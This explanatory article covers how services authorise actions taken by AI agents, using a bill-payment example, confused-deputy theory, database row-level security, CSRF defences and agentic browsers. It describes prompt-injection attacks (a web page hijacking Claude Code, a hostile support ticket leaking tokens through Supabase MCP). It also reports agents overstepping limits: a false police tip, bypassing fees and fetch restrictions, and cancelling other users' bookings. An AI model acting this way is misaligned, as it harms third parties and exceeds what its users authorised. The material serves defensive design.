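# Authorising actions taken by AI agents: provenance, user initiation and consent checks

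## What is there to authorise when an AI agent acts?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by operating other software. It may read files, search the web, send email, change a database or pay a bill. The user usually sets a goal without specifying the steps, so the model chooses the operations as it works. The services it uses receive its requests under the user's name. Authorisation is the decision whether to allow such a request, and services have traditionally based it on who is asking and what they are asking for. That works tolerably well as long as a request under a user's name comes from something the user did, which may not be the case when an agent makes the request.

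### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay 100 dollars to the payee named in a bill file. The program that runs the agent combines this request with a list of the available tools (here a file reader, a mailbox and a payment operation) and sends the combined text to the model. If the model outputs ordinary prose, the program shows it to the user and the run ends. If the model outputs a tool call, which is a request to run a named operation with particular arguments, the program runs the operation, appends the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. This loop continues until the model stops calling tools.

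For the bill, the first tool call opens the file, and the result contains an account number, say one ending in 4471. Suppose the agent also looks through the mailbox for anything about the bill and finds a message from someone else that supplies a different account, ending in 9026. The next output is a payment, and it could be either of these:

```
pay(amount = 100, payee = "account 4471")
pay(amount = 100, payee = "account 9026")
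```

The two calls differ only in the payee. The user asked for the payment to 4471.

In this loop, the model writes a line of text and ordinary code turns it into a payment, so other code could always inspect the call and refuse it before any money moves. The problem is that the model writes the line from a single text containing the user's request, the bill and the stranger's message. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts this with conventional distributed software, where programmers fix in code which component calls which and keep that logic apart from untrusted data. An agent works out its sequence of calls as it goes, from text that mixes instructions with outside material. The run leaves an execution trace, which is an ordered record of what happened. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists instructions,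 retrieved documents, tool calls and their outputs, memory operations and messages between agents among the trace's contents.

### How an agent comes to hold its user's credentials

Agents reach many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) describes MCP as an emerging standard for connecting agents to services, released in late 2024. A service offers its operations through an MCP server, and any agent program with an MCP client can call them.

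The service still has to know whose request it is handling. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation, a separate check, determines whether that party may do what it asks. A bank authenticates a customer who logs in, then authorises a payment by checking that the account to be debited belongs to that customer. The party whose authority an action relies on is usually called the principal, and can be a person, an organisation or a program.

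An agent often has no identity of its own at the bank, so it uses the user's. After a login, a website gives the browser a session cookie, a string that the browser attaches to every later request so that the user need not log in again. If an agent drives the browser, its requests carry the cookie too. An agent can also use OAuth, a standard that lets a user connect a program to a service without handing over a password. The user signs in at the service and agrees to a list of permissions, and the service issues the program a token to attach to its requests. The July 2026 specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026) requires the servers that issue tokens to implement version 2.1 of OAuth. Tools that run on the user's own machine can use a simpler method. Under an earlier edition of the Model Context Protocol, a local server that exchanges text directly with the agent program takes its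 credentials "from the environment", meaning from keys and settings already on the machine.

The chain can be longer than user, agent and bank. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that a typical deployment may involve a user, a host program and one or more clients, and that the authorisation relationships may cross organisational boundaries. But whichever route the request takes, the bank receives much the same thing, a valid credential that belongs to the user. The cookie is evidence that the user logged in at some point, and the token is evidence that the user once agreed to a connection, but neither is evidence that the user asked for this payment.

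### Four questions about one payment

*Whose credentials are these?* Authentication answers this one, and for both candidate payments the answer is the user's.

*May that principal do this to this object?* The service applies its permission rules, which can be as coarse as "may make payments" or as fine as row-level security, a database rule that decides for each row whether the current user may read or change it. Details of what the user allowed are easily lost before they reach the service. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one person. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential for sending mail in general. The mail service can validate that credential and still deliver the summary to someone else, because it never received the restriction on recipients. In the bill example, no restriction is lost. The bank customer is free to pay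 either account, so a correct rule about what this customer may do allows both calls.

*Who started the action?* An action has user initiation if the user's own request or gesture started it. To establish that, a system needs provenance, a record of where an action, or a value in it, came from. In the example, the user did ask for a payment, so both calls would pass a check that covers only whether the user started "a payment". But the account number 9026 came from the sender of the message, and the system can detect that only by checking the provenance of individual arguments.

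*Does any consent cover exactly this action?* Zhou and Zhang distinguish a grant, which delegates part of the user's authority to an agent under stated conditions, from an approval, which explicitly confirms a sensitive operation or widens the grant. The user's request is a grant in this sense. It lets the agent pay 100 dollars to the payee on the bill, presumably once. An approval may add less than it seems to. If the agent asks "Pay the 100-dollar bill?" without naming the account, the user's yes fits both calls equally well.

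Consent can also end while the credential remains valid. If the bank's confirmation fails to arrive, the agent cannot tell whether the payment went through, and a second attempt with the same valid token may pay the bill twice. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar case in which a user authorises the purchase of a single item and the agent delegates it to two purchasing agents, each allowed to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. They add that the user may have revoked the grant in the meantime, which requires a separate check.

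Put to the two candidate calls, the questions come out like this:

| Question | Payment to 4471, from the bill | Payment to 9026, from the message |
|---|---|---|
| Whose credentials are these? | The user's | The user's |
| May that principal do this to this object? | Yes | Yes |
| Who started the action? | The user, who pointed to the bill for the payee | The user started a payment; the message's sender chose the payee |
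| Does any consent cover exactly this action? | Yes, the request itself | No |

A service that stops after the second row will execute whichever call arrives. If that call is the payment to 9026, the agent has become what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that uses one party's authority on an object named by another without checking that the authority and the object belong together.

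### Three places an action can come from

An action in an agent's run can originate with the user, with content that the agent read, or with the agent itself.

When a user says "pay this bill", it is fairly easy to tell what they have authorised, but most requests leave a lot unsaid. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who wants a report made from approved records. One plan processes those records locally. Another retrieves a broader set of data and sends it to an outside analysis service. Even if both plans produce an equally good report, the second discloses data to a party the user may never have considered. Permission to reach a goal one way need not cover another way, so completing the task doesn't prove that the agent stayed within what the user delegated.

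The second origin is the content an agent reads. Language models learn to follow instructions written in ordinary language, and this content is often in ordinary language too. If a web page, email or document contains text phrased as an instruction, the model may act on it as though the user had given it. This is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker doesn't address the agent directly and only has to leave text where the agent will read it. Developers can mark which text came from the user and train models to respect the marking. This makes a model less likely to follow the wrong party, but does not guarantee that it won't.

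In *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, Constantin (2026) reports that a researcher asked Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, to summarise a web page. The agent ran the attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts. Anthropic responded that the behaviour is working as designed. The user had asked for a summary, and nothing between the model's output and the machine required the command to relate to that request.

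Forbidding content from influencing the agent would not work, because the bill is itself content and the agent has to take the account number from it. Zhou and Zhang instead distinguish sources by the role they play. In their example, a trusted directory identifies Alice as the partner contact whom the user's grant already allows, while a retrieved document contains a request to copy in Bob as well. Both texts are relevant to the task, but the directory helps carry out a choice the user made, while adding Bob is a new choice that someone with the authority has to make. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish influence from support, since a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. The message with account 9026 fits that description, and would even if it contained no instruction and merely stated an account number in a plausible tone.

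An AI agent can also take actions that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which Claude models did this on real websites and servers. The report sorts them into four groups: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past limits in the model's own page-fetching tool. Some cases involved US government sites. Anthropic judges that the real-world impact was minimal.

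In the best documented case, Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a very open task, which was to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them. On July 18 the model reached a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia that included a police tip form. *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. The page gave no description of a perpetrator. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police later found the submission in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

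The first two questions help little here, because anyone can use a public tip form. The case depends on consent. Anthropic had given the model a list of forbidden acts, including logging in, opening accounts, typing in personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive. Bot Mutiny quotes the report as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The model therefore broke no explicit rule about forms, but nobody had authorised it to tell the police about a sighting that never happened. A list of prohibitions omits whatever its writer failed to think of, and treating those omissions as permitted is a choice about authorisation, whether or not anyone made it deliberately.

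In other cases there was a restriction and the model went past it. Anderson mentions a government website where Claude submitted forms instead of stopping before submission. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes Claude querying a state agency's database without paying its fee. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Rijo notes that the report gives neither a count of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred, so it is unclear how common the behaviour is. The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026) describes a small outside test in which the security firm Aikido ran Claude Opus 4.6 ten times inside the agent program OpenClaw. The agent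 got around a seven-day booking limit in nine runs and cancelled another member's reservation in two. Ten runs of one task are weak evidence of rates elsewhere, but they suggest that such behaviour need not be rare.

Persistence also makes the third question harder to answer. An agent that cancels a stranger's booking to make room for its user is acting on the user's request in a loose causal sense, because it would not have cancelled the booking without that request. The same is true of almost every call in an agent's run, including the payment to 9026. If user initiation meant only that the action followed a request, it would exclude almost nothing. A usable test has to connect the particular operation, and the values in it, to something the user asked for.

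## What does a row-level permission check decide, and what does it leave open?

Applications use row-level security to stop one customer from accessing another's records, and PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, has it built in. Because its rules apply to individual rows, it is the ordinary permission check most likely to distinguish the payment to account 4471 from the payment to 9026, if any could.

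### How PostgreSQL decides about a row

PostgreSQL checks permissions at two levels, the table and the row. An administrator first grants a role (PostgreSQL's term for a database account or a group of them) the right to read, insert, update or delete rows in a table. According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, a new table has no row-level policies, so the right applies equally to every row.

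The second layer is row-level security, which the table's owner has to enable. PostgreSQL then blocks anyone subject to it from reading or changing rows until the owner writes policies. Each policy contains an expression that is true or false for a given row. PostgreSQL evaluates this expression before the conditions in the user's own query, except that a few functions marked as safe from data leaks may run first. *Row Level Security*, a guide from the PostgreSQL hosting company Supabase, compares a policy to adding a WHERE clause, which selects rows, to every query on the table.

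A policy can contain a USING expression, which tests rows already in the table, and a WITH CHECK expression, which tests rows that a command would create. According to PostgreSQL's *CREATE POLICY*, reading and deleting involve only USING, inserting involves only WITH CHECK, and updating involves both, because the old row must pass USING and the new version must pass WITH CHECK. If a new row fails WITH CHECK, PostgreSQL raises an error and aborts the whole command, whereas it leaves rows that fail USING out of the result without an error.

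That silence can mislead an agent. Suppose a manager asks for the company's total spending, but the manager's role gives access to only one department's records. The query returns that department's total, with no indication that the rest of the company is missing. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), a paper on agents that query company data, treats this as a separate authorisation problem and recommends that the agent reject such a request, explain which part it answered, or ask the user to narrow it. PostgreSQL has a setting, useful mainly for backups, that raises an error whenever a policy would filter the result.

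Most policies compare a value in the row with the current user. In PostgreSQL, `current_user` is the role the command runs under. A web application may serve thousands of customers through one shared role, so it needs another way to tell the database which customer is making the request. Supabase provides `auth.uid()`, which returns that user's ID.

Superusers and roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute skip the policies altogether. A table's owner normally does too, unless the owner chooses to be bound by them. A view, which is a stored query that others can use like a table, often runs with its creator's rights, so it can return rows that the policies on the underlying table would have hidden. Administrators need some of these exemptions, since a backup that silently left out rows would be useless. But you can't conclude much from the fact that a table has row-level security until you know which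 role the agent connects as.

### Both payments pass

Suppose the bank keeps payment instructions in a PostgreSQL table and the user's role is `dana`. A short policy could let customers see and create only their own payments:

```sql
CREATE TABLE payments (payer text, payee text, amount numeric);
GRANT SELECT, INSERT ON payments TO dana;

ALTER TABLE payments ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_payments ON payments
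  USING (payer = current_user)
  WITH CHECK (payer = current_user);
```

The agent connects as `dana`, and the database receives one of these commands:

```sql
INSERT INTO payments VALUES ('dana', 'account 4471', 100);
INSERT INTO payments VALUES ('dana', 'account 9026', 100);
```

For the first command, PostgreSQL finds that `dana` has the right to insert into the table, that row-level security is on, and that a policy applies. Because the command creates a row, PostgreSQL evaluates the policy's WITH CHECK expression. Both `payer` and `current_user` are `dana`, so the expression is true and PostgreSQL inserts the row. The second command passes the same checks because the expression doesn't refer to the payee.

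A stricter policy is possible. PostgreSQL lets a policy query other tables, so the bank could keep a list of payees that each customer has approved and refuse payments to anyone else. This is a sensible rule, and it would stop the bad payment if Dana had never approved 9026. But it would also stop the good payment if this were the first bill from that company, and it would allow the bad one if 9026 belonged to somebody Dana had paid before.

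There is a more basic limit. Imagine that Dana really does owe 100 dollars to the holder of account 9026 and asks the agent to pay it. The resulting command is identical, character for character, to the one that the stranger's message produced. No policy on this table can accept one and refuse the other. In general terms, a row-level check computes

decision = *f*(principal, row, operation)

and a function gives the same output whenever its inputs are the same. Who started the action is not among the inputs. Two requests that agree on principal, row and operation therefore get the same answer, whether they began with the user, with a web page or with the agent.

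PostgreSQL policies can use a few inputs besides these three. One example in the documentation hides records from an administrator who connects over a network, and Supabase shows a policy that requires a second login factor before an update. These conditions add inputs to *f*, but the agent sends either payment over the same connection and under the same login, so the added inputs don't distinguish the two. A developer could add a field for who started the action, and the policy could test it in one line, but it is harder to ensure that the field is filled in truthfully. If the agent fills it in, the value is only as reliable as the agent.

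Siu, He and colleagues (2026) make the argument more generally in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*. They list six things that a decision about an agent's action depends on: the user's prompt, the actions and results so far, the agent's memory, the state of outside systems, which sources are currently authenticated, and a graph of who may access what. Traditional access control corresponds only to the graph. In their example, the same database query can be a legitimate stock check or unauthorised access to data, depending on who initiated it. A defence that ignores the relevant context cannot separate such cases "regardless of its sophistication", which is a point of logic and needs no experiment. They define the missing information through idealised functions, such as one that identifies which input an agent was following, but do not assume that anyone can build these perfectly.

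### A support ticket and a role that skips the rules

In July 2025 the security company General Analysis published a demonstration that people still cite as a failure of row-level security. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, by the programmer Simon Willison, describes the set-up. A company runs its customer support on a Supabase database. Customers write messages into support tickets, and a separate table holds integration tokens that no customer should see. A developer at the company has connected Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, to the database through Supabase's MCP server.

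The developer asks the agent to list the latest tickets. One ticket, written by an attacker, contains text phrased as instructions to the agent. The agent treats the text as part of its task, reads the private table and adds the contents, including the tokens, to the ticket as a new message. The attacker can read replies to their own ticket, so they now have the tokens. They did not log in as anyone else or break a password.

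The agent connected as `service_role`, which bypasses row-level security, so the policies on the private table did not apply. Willison calls this a "lethal trifecta", his name for a system that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Users usually create this combination by connecting several MCP servers to one agent, but here a single server provided all three. He acknowledges that Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only configuration, which would have blocked the write.

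Supabase replied on 16 September 2025 in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, denying that MCP bypasses its database protections, which "remain fully enforced". It acknowledged that the server had operated at a higher privilege in this case, and said that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP. General Analysis and Supabase describe the same facts, although their accounts seem to conflict. PostgreSQL exempts certain roles from its policies, and the agent held one of those roles, so PostgreSQL correctly applied the exemption, as its administrators had configured it to do.

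Supabase was more candid about its other defences. It had wrapped query results in warnings not to follow commands found in the data, tested those warnings on weaker models, and experimented with classifiers to spot dangerous content. These measures lowered the risk without removing it. Its main advice became to keep agents away from production data entirely, although it recognised that many users build directly on their live databases.

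One of the demonstration's two faults is that the agent's role was far too broad for reading support tickets. If the role had been limited to the ticket tables, the query for the tokens would have failed, whatever the ticket contained.

The other fault is that the agent followed instructions in a customer's text, and narrowing its role would not fix that. Someone who answers support tickets must be able to read and reply to every customer's ticket. A hostile ticket could still cause an agent with exactly those rights to copy one customer's complaint into another customer's thread, because the policy would permit both the read and the reply. Read-only mode blocks the reply but not the read, and the agent could still send the data out through another connected tool, such as email. Supabase calls prompt injection the "number one concern" even in read-only mode, and notes that an agent may expose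 sensitive data while row-level security still applies.

### What if the agent has exactly the user's rights?

Not everyone thinks a further check is needed. In *AI Agents Security*, the software developer Ayende Rahien argues that a company should stop trying to make its agent resist manipulation and instead treat it as an untrusted party with the same access as the user it represents. A shop's agent, for example, may read the current customer's invoices and the product catalogue, because the customer can already see both. It may make changes only through the shop's API, which enforces the shop's business rules and keeps its audit trail.

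Under this design, a customer who persuades the agent to request a neighbour's orders does not receive them, much as if they had edited the user ID in a web address. This holds even if the agent doesn't detect the manipulation, because it cannot access the neighbour's data. Ayende concludes that the agent can do no damage that the user could not do alone.

This is right for reads, which are a large part of what a shop needs. If the agent fetches only rows that the customer may see, and shows them only to that customer, then even a confused agent discloses nothing new. Permission rules are also more practical than trying to train the problem away, because a developer can test a rule and know what it will do. *Beyond Document Retrieval* similarly argues for keeping policy in deterministic code, because when the model decides what users may see, every edit to the prompt could affect security.

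A row-level check does not prevent unwanted writes to the user's own rows. Dana could pay account 9026 by hand, so an agent with Dana's rights can pay it too. The API's validation would catch an overdrawn account or a malformed number, but this payment has neither problem. Ayende's conclusion remains literally true even though Dana loses 100 dollars. One commenter on the post points out that an agent can cause damage that the user *would* not cause, such as buying gift cards for a stranger or mistakenly raising a monthly contribution tenfold.

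Ayende's reply distinguishes a risk to the user from a risk to the system. A grandmother who buys gift cards for a supposed grandson has a problem, but the bank does not. If a bank teller falls for the same call, the bank has a problem. Ayende's design protects the shop and its other customers from whatever one customer's agent may do. It gives that customer much less protection from their own agent, such as when a payment goes to the wrong account.

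Messages to outsiders cause the most trouble. If a user is allowed to read their own invoices and to email anyone, an agent with both permissions can send those invoices to a stranger, and each step will pass a permission check. Microsoft patched a flaw of roughly this kind in its Copilot assistant. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that an attacker could have extracted potentially sensitive information from a user's connected Microsoft 365 services. Microsoft stated that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. A check on whether the user was entitled to read that information would presumably have passed.

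The commenters also point out that some users work inside the system, such as bank staff, human resources departments and developers with access to live data. For them, "exactly the user's rights" can mean almost everything. Supabase now warns in its documentation that its MCP server runs with the developer's permissions, so developers should not offer it to their customers. In General Analysis's Supabase scenario, the user was a developer with wide access, so matching the agent's rights to the user's would have left the private table open. The agent needed fewer rights than the user, but how many fewer can't be worked out from the user's permissions.

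Ayende concedes that anything an agent reads may influence it, including product reviews by other customers. His answer is to restrict which actions the agent can direct and to hand risky reading to a separate agent with narrower abilities. Both are good ideas, but they go beyond giving the agent the user's rights, so in practice he does not rely on that rule alone.

### Limiting the damage

Narrow permissions are useful even if they don't catch every bad action, because they limit what a successful attack can reach. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published in December 2025 by the British government's National Cyber Security Centre, advises developers to treat a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quotes the agency's view that prompt injection "will remain a residual risk" that no product can fully remove.

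Many agents can access more data than their task requires. CJ Brewer's *Whose query is this?* describes a support agent that connects to a database under a service account, which belongs to an application rather than a person. The account can read every customer's row because the application as a whole needs them all, but each ticket concerns a single customer. If a hostile ticket makes the agent fetch the whole table, the attacker has gained no new privileges, because the agent already had permission to read every row.

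Several database products deal with this by passing the end user's identity to the query. In an Oracle workshop, an agent answers shipping questions for two people. The chief financial officer sees voyages in every ocean and the declared cargo values. A regional fleet manager asks the same question and sees only voyages in the Pacific and Indian Oceans, with the cargo values blanked out. The agent's code is the same for both, and the database filters the rows before the agent receives them. The workshop also runs queries without the agent to confirm that the database does the filtering.

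A row-level check works only if the agent cannot choose its own identity. In Oracle's design, only one trusted procedure can set the identity, and the database rejects direct writes to it. The surrounding code calls the procedure at the start of each turn and clears the identity afterwards, so that one person's access doesn't carry over to the next. The agent's queries use the same connection, so the tool that runs them must also be unable to call the procedure. If no identity is set, the workshop makes every row visible to keep earlier exercises working. Live systems should not copy this default, because forgetting to set the identity would expose the whole database.

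Brewer's company, CipherStash, sells a different version of the same idea. It encrypts each value with a key that depends on a person's or agent's identity, so an agent can fetch the whole table but read only its own share. Brewer acknowledges that an agent working for one customer can still leak that customer's data to whoever steered it.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) extends the approach beyond databases to calendars, travel sites and payment wallets, whether the agent uses them through an API or a browser. Each permission pairs a set of resources with an action, such as "June 2026, read" for a calendar. When the agent makes a call, AC4A intercepts it, and code supplied by the application uses the call's arguments to work out which permissions it needs. AC4A refuses the call unless the user's grants together cover all of them. In a browser, it hides the forbidden parts of the page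 before the agent can see them.

Sharma and Grossman tested AC4A on a flight booking. An agent with permission to read the calendar for June could not read July, and it could not add an event on 29 June because it had no permission to create one. It could search for flights, but it could not book one until the user allowed that specific flight. It then needed a further permission to read the credit card. They triggered the forbidden requests by hand, so the trial shows that AC4A blocks such requests, but not how often agents make them. AC4A also depends on an accurate mapping from each application's calls to the permissions they need. If the calendar's code reports that a call needs only January when it actually reads into February, AC4A cannot detect the error.

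Applied to the bill, AC4A can do something that Dana's row-level policy did not. Suppose Dana grants the agent permission to create payments to account 4471 and to nobody else:

| | Payment to 4471 | Payment to 9026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission the call needs | Account 4471, create | Account 9026, create |
| Permission Dana granted | Account 4471, create | Account 4471, create |
| What remains | Nothing | Account 9026, create |
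| Decision | Allow | Refuse |

But Dana asked the agent to find the account number in the bill, and presumably hasn't looked it up herself. Permission to pay any account would save her from having to, but it would allow both payments. AC4A can also have a language model work out the missing permissions. In one mode, the user must confirm them. In another, which Sharma and Grossman call "YOLO" and describe as not secure at all, the system grants them automatically and the agent tries again. An agent that had chosen 9026 would be refused once, then get the permission and pay, leaving a log entry.

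Sharma and Grossman call access control "necessary but insufficient". It can keep an agent within its permissions, but it cannot ensure that the agent chooses the correct permitted action. Even the narrow permission for account 4471 does not limit the amount to 100 dollars, because AC4A has no convenient way to express amounts. A rule such as "checkout under 200 dollars" would have to define those purchases as a separate kind of resource. The permission also lasts until somebody removes it. In Sharma and Grossman's example, a user lets an agent change one calendar event, and the agent later uses the same permission to delete another event on that date. A permission that expired after one use would prevent this, but somebody would have to decide when it expires, and AC4A leaves that decision open.

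## How do services check where a request came from, and why does an agent defeat the check?

Neither a row-level policy nor AC4A accounts for who chose the payee. Engineers encountered this gap decades ago in programs without AI, and the checks they built against it still protect most websites. Those checks work well against the attackers they were designed for, but they assume that only the user can press the button on the genuine page, which was a safe assumption until recently.

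### The compiler and the billing file

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gave the fault its name. Hardy describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone could run it and name a file to receive its debugging output. The company also wanted the compiler to record statistics on how people used the programming language in a file called STAT in SYSX, so the administrators gave it permission to write any file in that directory.

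The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A user who had learned the file's name told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The operating system let the compiler open BILL for writing because the compiler had the necessary licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. If the compiler refused to write outside the user's own directory, it would block people who had good reason to send output elsewhere. If it refused to write in SYSX, it would block anyone with legitimate access to that directory. If it refused only the name BILL, other sensitive files in SYSX would remain exposed, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever another one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the administrators added the licence,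 which made it wrong even though nobody had changed it.

According to Hardy, the compiler holds authority from two parties but cannot indicate to the operating system which one it is using. It is supposed to write statistics on Tymshare's authority and debugging output on the user's, but both requests look the same. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities before opening a file. If the compiler had opened BILL on the user's authority, the request would have failed. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and some authorities did not involve files. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

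He came to prefer a remedy called the capability, a token that both identifies an object and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT. A user who wanted debugging output would pass in a capability for the output file, and the compiler would write to that file without handling a file name. A user without a capability for BILL could not make the compiler write to it. UT Austin's lecture slides, *Confused Deputy*, illustrate the idea with the file descriptor, the handle a program receives for one specific open file.

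In the bill example, the agent is in the compiler's position. Its authority to pay comes from Dana's session, and the account number comes from something it has read. A capability for this errand would let the agent pay 100 dollars to account 4471 and do nothing else, so it couldn't pay the account in the stranger's message. Most web services instead accept a cookie that carries all of the user's authority, and they read the name of the object from a different part of the request.

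### Request forgery

That separation produced a well-known web security fault, cross-site request forgery. *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, a page on the web developer reference site MDN, explains it with a bank transfer. A customer has logged in to a bank, so the browser holds the bank's session cookie. The customer then visits an unrelated site, where a page makes the browser send the bank a request to transfer money to a payee the site's owner chose. The browser may attach the cookie, since the request is going to the bank. If it does, the bank receives a valid cookie and transfers the money, because it never checks which page the request came from. The article *Cross-Site Request Forgery* classifies this as a confused deputy attack, with the browser as the deputy.

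An existing browser rule, the same-origin policy, helps with the repair. It stops a script on one origin (the combination of a page's protocol, host name and port) from reading pages on another. A hostile page can therefore cause a request to the bank but cannot read the bank's pages.

Secret form tokens rely on this. Whenever the bank serves its transfer form, it includes a random value that nobody can guess. The browser sends the value back with the completed form, and the bank refuses any request that lacks it. A page on another site can't read the form, so it can't supply the value. The main drawback is that developers have to add and check a token on every form, although many web frameworks now automate most of this.

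Servers can also rely on what the browser reports about a request. The `Origin` header names the origin of the page that caused the request, and the bank can refuse changes requested from any origin but its own. To do so, its software has to know its own origin, which is awkward when it runs behind a proxy. The `SameSite` setting on a cookie makes the browser withhold the cookie from some requests. With the value `Strict`, the browser never attaches the cookie to a request from another site, so a customer who follows a link from elsewhere appears to be logged out. The value `Lax` makes an exception when the user moves to a new page by a request method intended only for reading. MDN recommends `SameSite` as a supplement to other defences, partly because the setting treats all the subdomains of a site as equally trustworthy.

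*Cross-Site Request Forgery* describes a newer header, `Sec-Fetch-Site`, as the recommended defence. The browser sets it to `same-origin`, `same-site`, `cross-site` or `none`, and scripts on a page cannot alter it. `none` means that no website caused the request, for instance because the user typed the address or opened a bookmark. W3C's *Fetch Metadata Request Headers* (2025), the draft standard, suggests that servers may trust requests marked `none` because they "somehow represent a user’s direct intent". It also calls the step for detecting such requests "somewhat poorly-defined" and leaves each browser to decide which interactions count.

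A companion header, `Sec-Fetch-User`, comes closest to showing who started an action. According to MDN's *Sec-Fetch-User*, a server can use it to tell whether the user originated a navigation (a move to a new page). The browser sends the header with the value `?1` if a user's gesture triggered the navigation and omits it otherwise. The header does not cover other kinds of request.

### What browsers and phones accept as a gesture

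Browsers keep a record of recent gestures, called user activation, and use it to decide whether a page may do things that annoy or endanger people, such as opening a pop-up window. Under the HTML standard, as quoted in a bug report by Nguyen (2023), *[user-activation] Fix html/user-activation/activation-trigger-pointerevent.html WPT*, an event counts only if it is of a listed type, such as a key press, and the browser has marked it as trusted. A page's own script cannot mark an event it creates as trusted. Mouse movements and scrolling don't count because people do both without meaning anything by them, according to MDN's *Sticky activation*.

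A gesture leaves a lasting record that the user has interacted with the page and starts a short timer. While the timer runs, the page has what WebKit's *The User Activation API* calls transient activation. Some features use this up immediately, so one click opens only one pop-up, as MDN's *Transient activation* describes. Eric (2020), in *Browser Basics User Gestures*, gives Chrome's limit as five seconds and calls the protection weak because it sometimes allows what the user didn't want and sometimes blocks what they did. Activation shows only that somebody interacted with the page a moment ago, so clicking to see the next photograph activates the page just as much as clicking to open a window.

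A stronger design ties each gesture to a particular operation. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) criticised the permission systems on phones and computers of the time. Some asked for every permission at installation, when users paid little attention, and others interrupted with prompts that people learned to ignore. Roesner and colleagues proposed inferring permission from something the user was already doing.

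Suppose an app needs a photograph. In one design, the app sets aside a space on the screen, and a trusted program that controls the camera draws the shutter button there. When the user presses the button, the trusted program takes one picture and passes it to the app, which never gains access to the camera itself. Another approach, input-driven access control, allows whichever request arrives immediately after a user's input. *AWare Preventing Abuse of Privacy Sensitive Sensors via Operation Bindings* points out that a malicious app could get its own request in first. With a dedicated button, the malicious app would gain nothing by doing so, because a press authorises only the operation tied to that button.

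The design depends on two guarantees from the kernel, the core of the operating system. First, no app can draw over the button, and the button works only after it has been fully visible in one place for 200 milliseconds, so it can't suddenly appear under a finger that is already moving to press. Second, the kernel accepts input only from physical devices such as the touchscreen or mouse, and no app can generate input for another. Roesner and colleagues also allow permanent grants, but they consider these riskier because later uses of the permission no longer coincide with anything the user does. In their survey of popular Android apps, only about 5% needed a permanent grant.

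### An agent on the genuine page

All of these checks were meant to separate the user from a hostile website or a hostile app. An agent that drives the user's browser is neither. If it has picked up account 9026 from the stranger's message, it opens the bank's own payment page, types the number into the bank's own form and presses the bank's own button. The bank's checks then give these results:

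| Check | Request forged by another site's page | Agent using the bank's own form |
|---|---|---|
| Secret form token | Missing or wrong | Correct |
| `Origin` header | The other site | The bank |
| `SameSite=Strict` cookie | Browser withholds it | Browser sends it |
| `Sec-Fetch-Site` | `cross-site` | `same-origin` |
| `Sec-Fetch-User` (navigations only) | Absent if no gesture triggered the request | Present if the automated click counts as a gesture |

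The bank would see the same values as in the right-hand column if Dana filled in the form herself. Only the last row is uncertain, because it depends on how the agent produces its clicks. Browser developers routinely use software to trigger user activation. In one test on Searchfox, a searchable copy of browser source code, an automated driver clicks on a page and the browser must then report that the user has activated it. The tests for the `Sec-Fetch` headers, also on Searchfox, use the same driver to simulate a user's click. An agent that clicks through a similar interface will presumably look like a user too. Some agents run as browser extensions, and the W3C draft encourages browsers to label requests that extensions make. But if an extension presses a button on the bank's page, the page makes the request, so the label may not appear.

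User-driven access control works better in principle. If the kernel requires physical input, an agent cannot press a trusted button. The user would have to make the last press, which keeps the check intact but prevents the user from delegating the whole task. If the operating system lets the agent generate input, a press no longer shows that the user made it. Even a physical press wouldn't show which payee Dana meant. Roesner and colleagues explicitly set aside the problem of an app that supplies different content from what the user had in mind.

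In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined seven browsers with built-in agents to see how far they had moved away from the older assumptions (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026). Some agents could only read. Firefox's, for example, received only the text of a page, when the user pressed a "summarise" button. Others could act on pages, and some of these also read material embedded from other sites, which the same-origin policy would have stopped a script from reading. In ChatGPT Atlas's agent mode, Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out a complete attack in which one site stole data from another. Several other browsers met the preconditions for such an attack, and in the least restrictive ones, a successful injection could also forge user actions on other sites.

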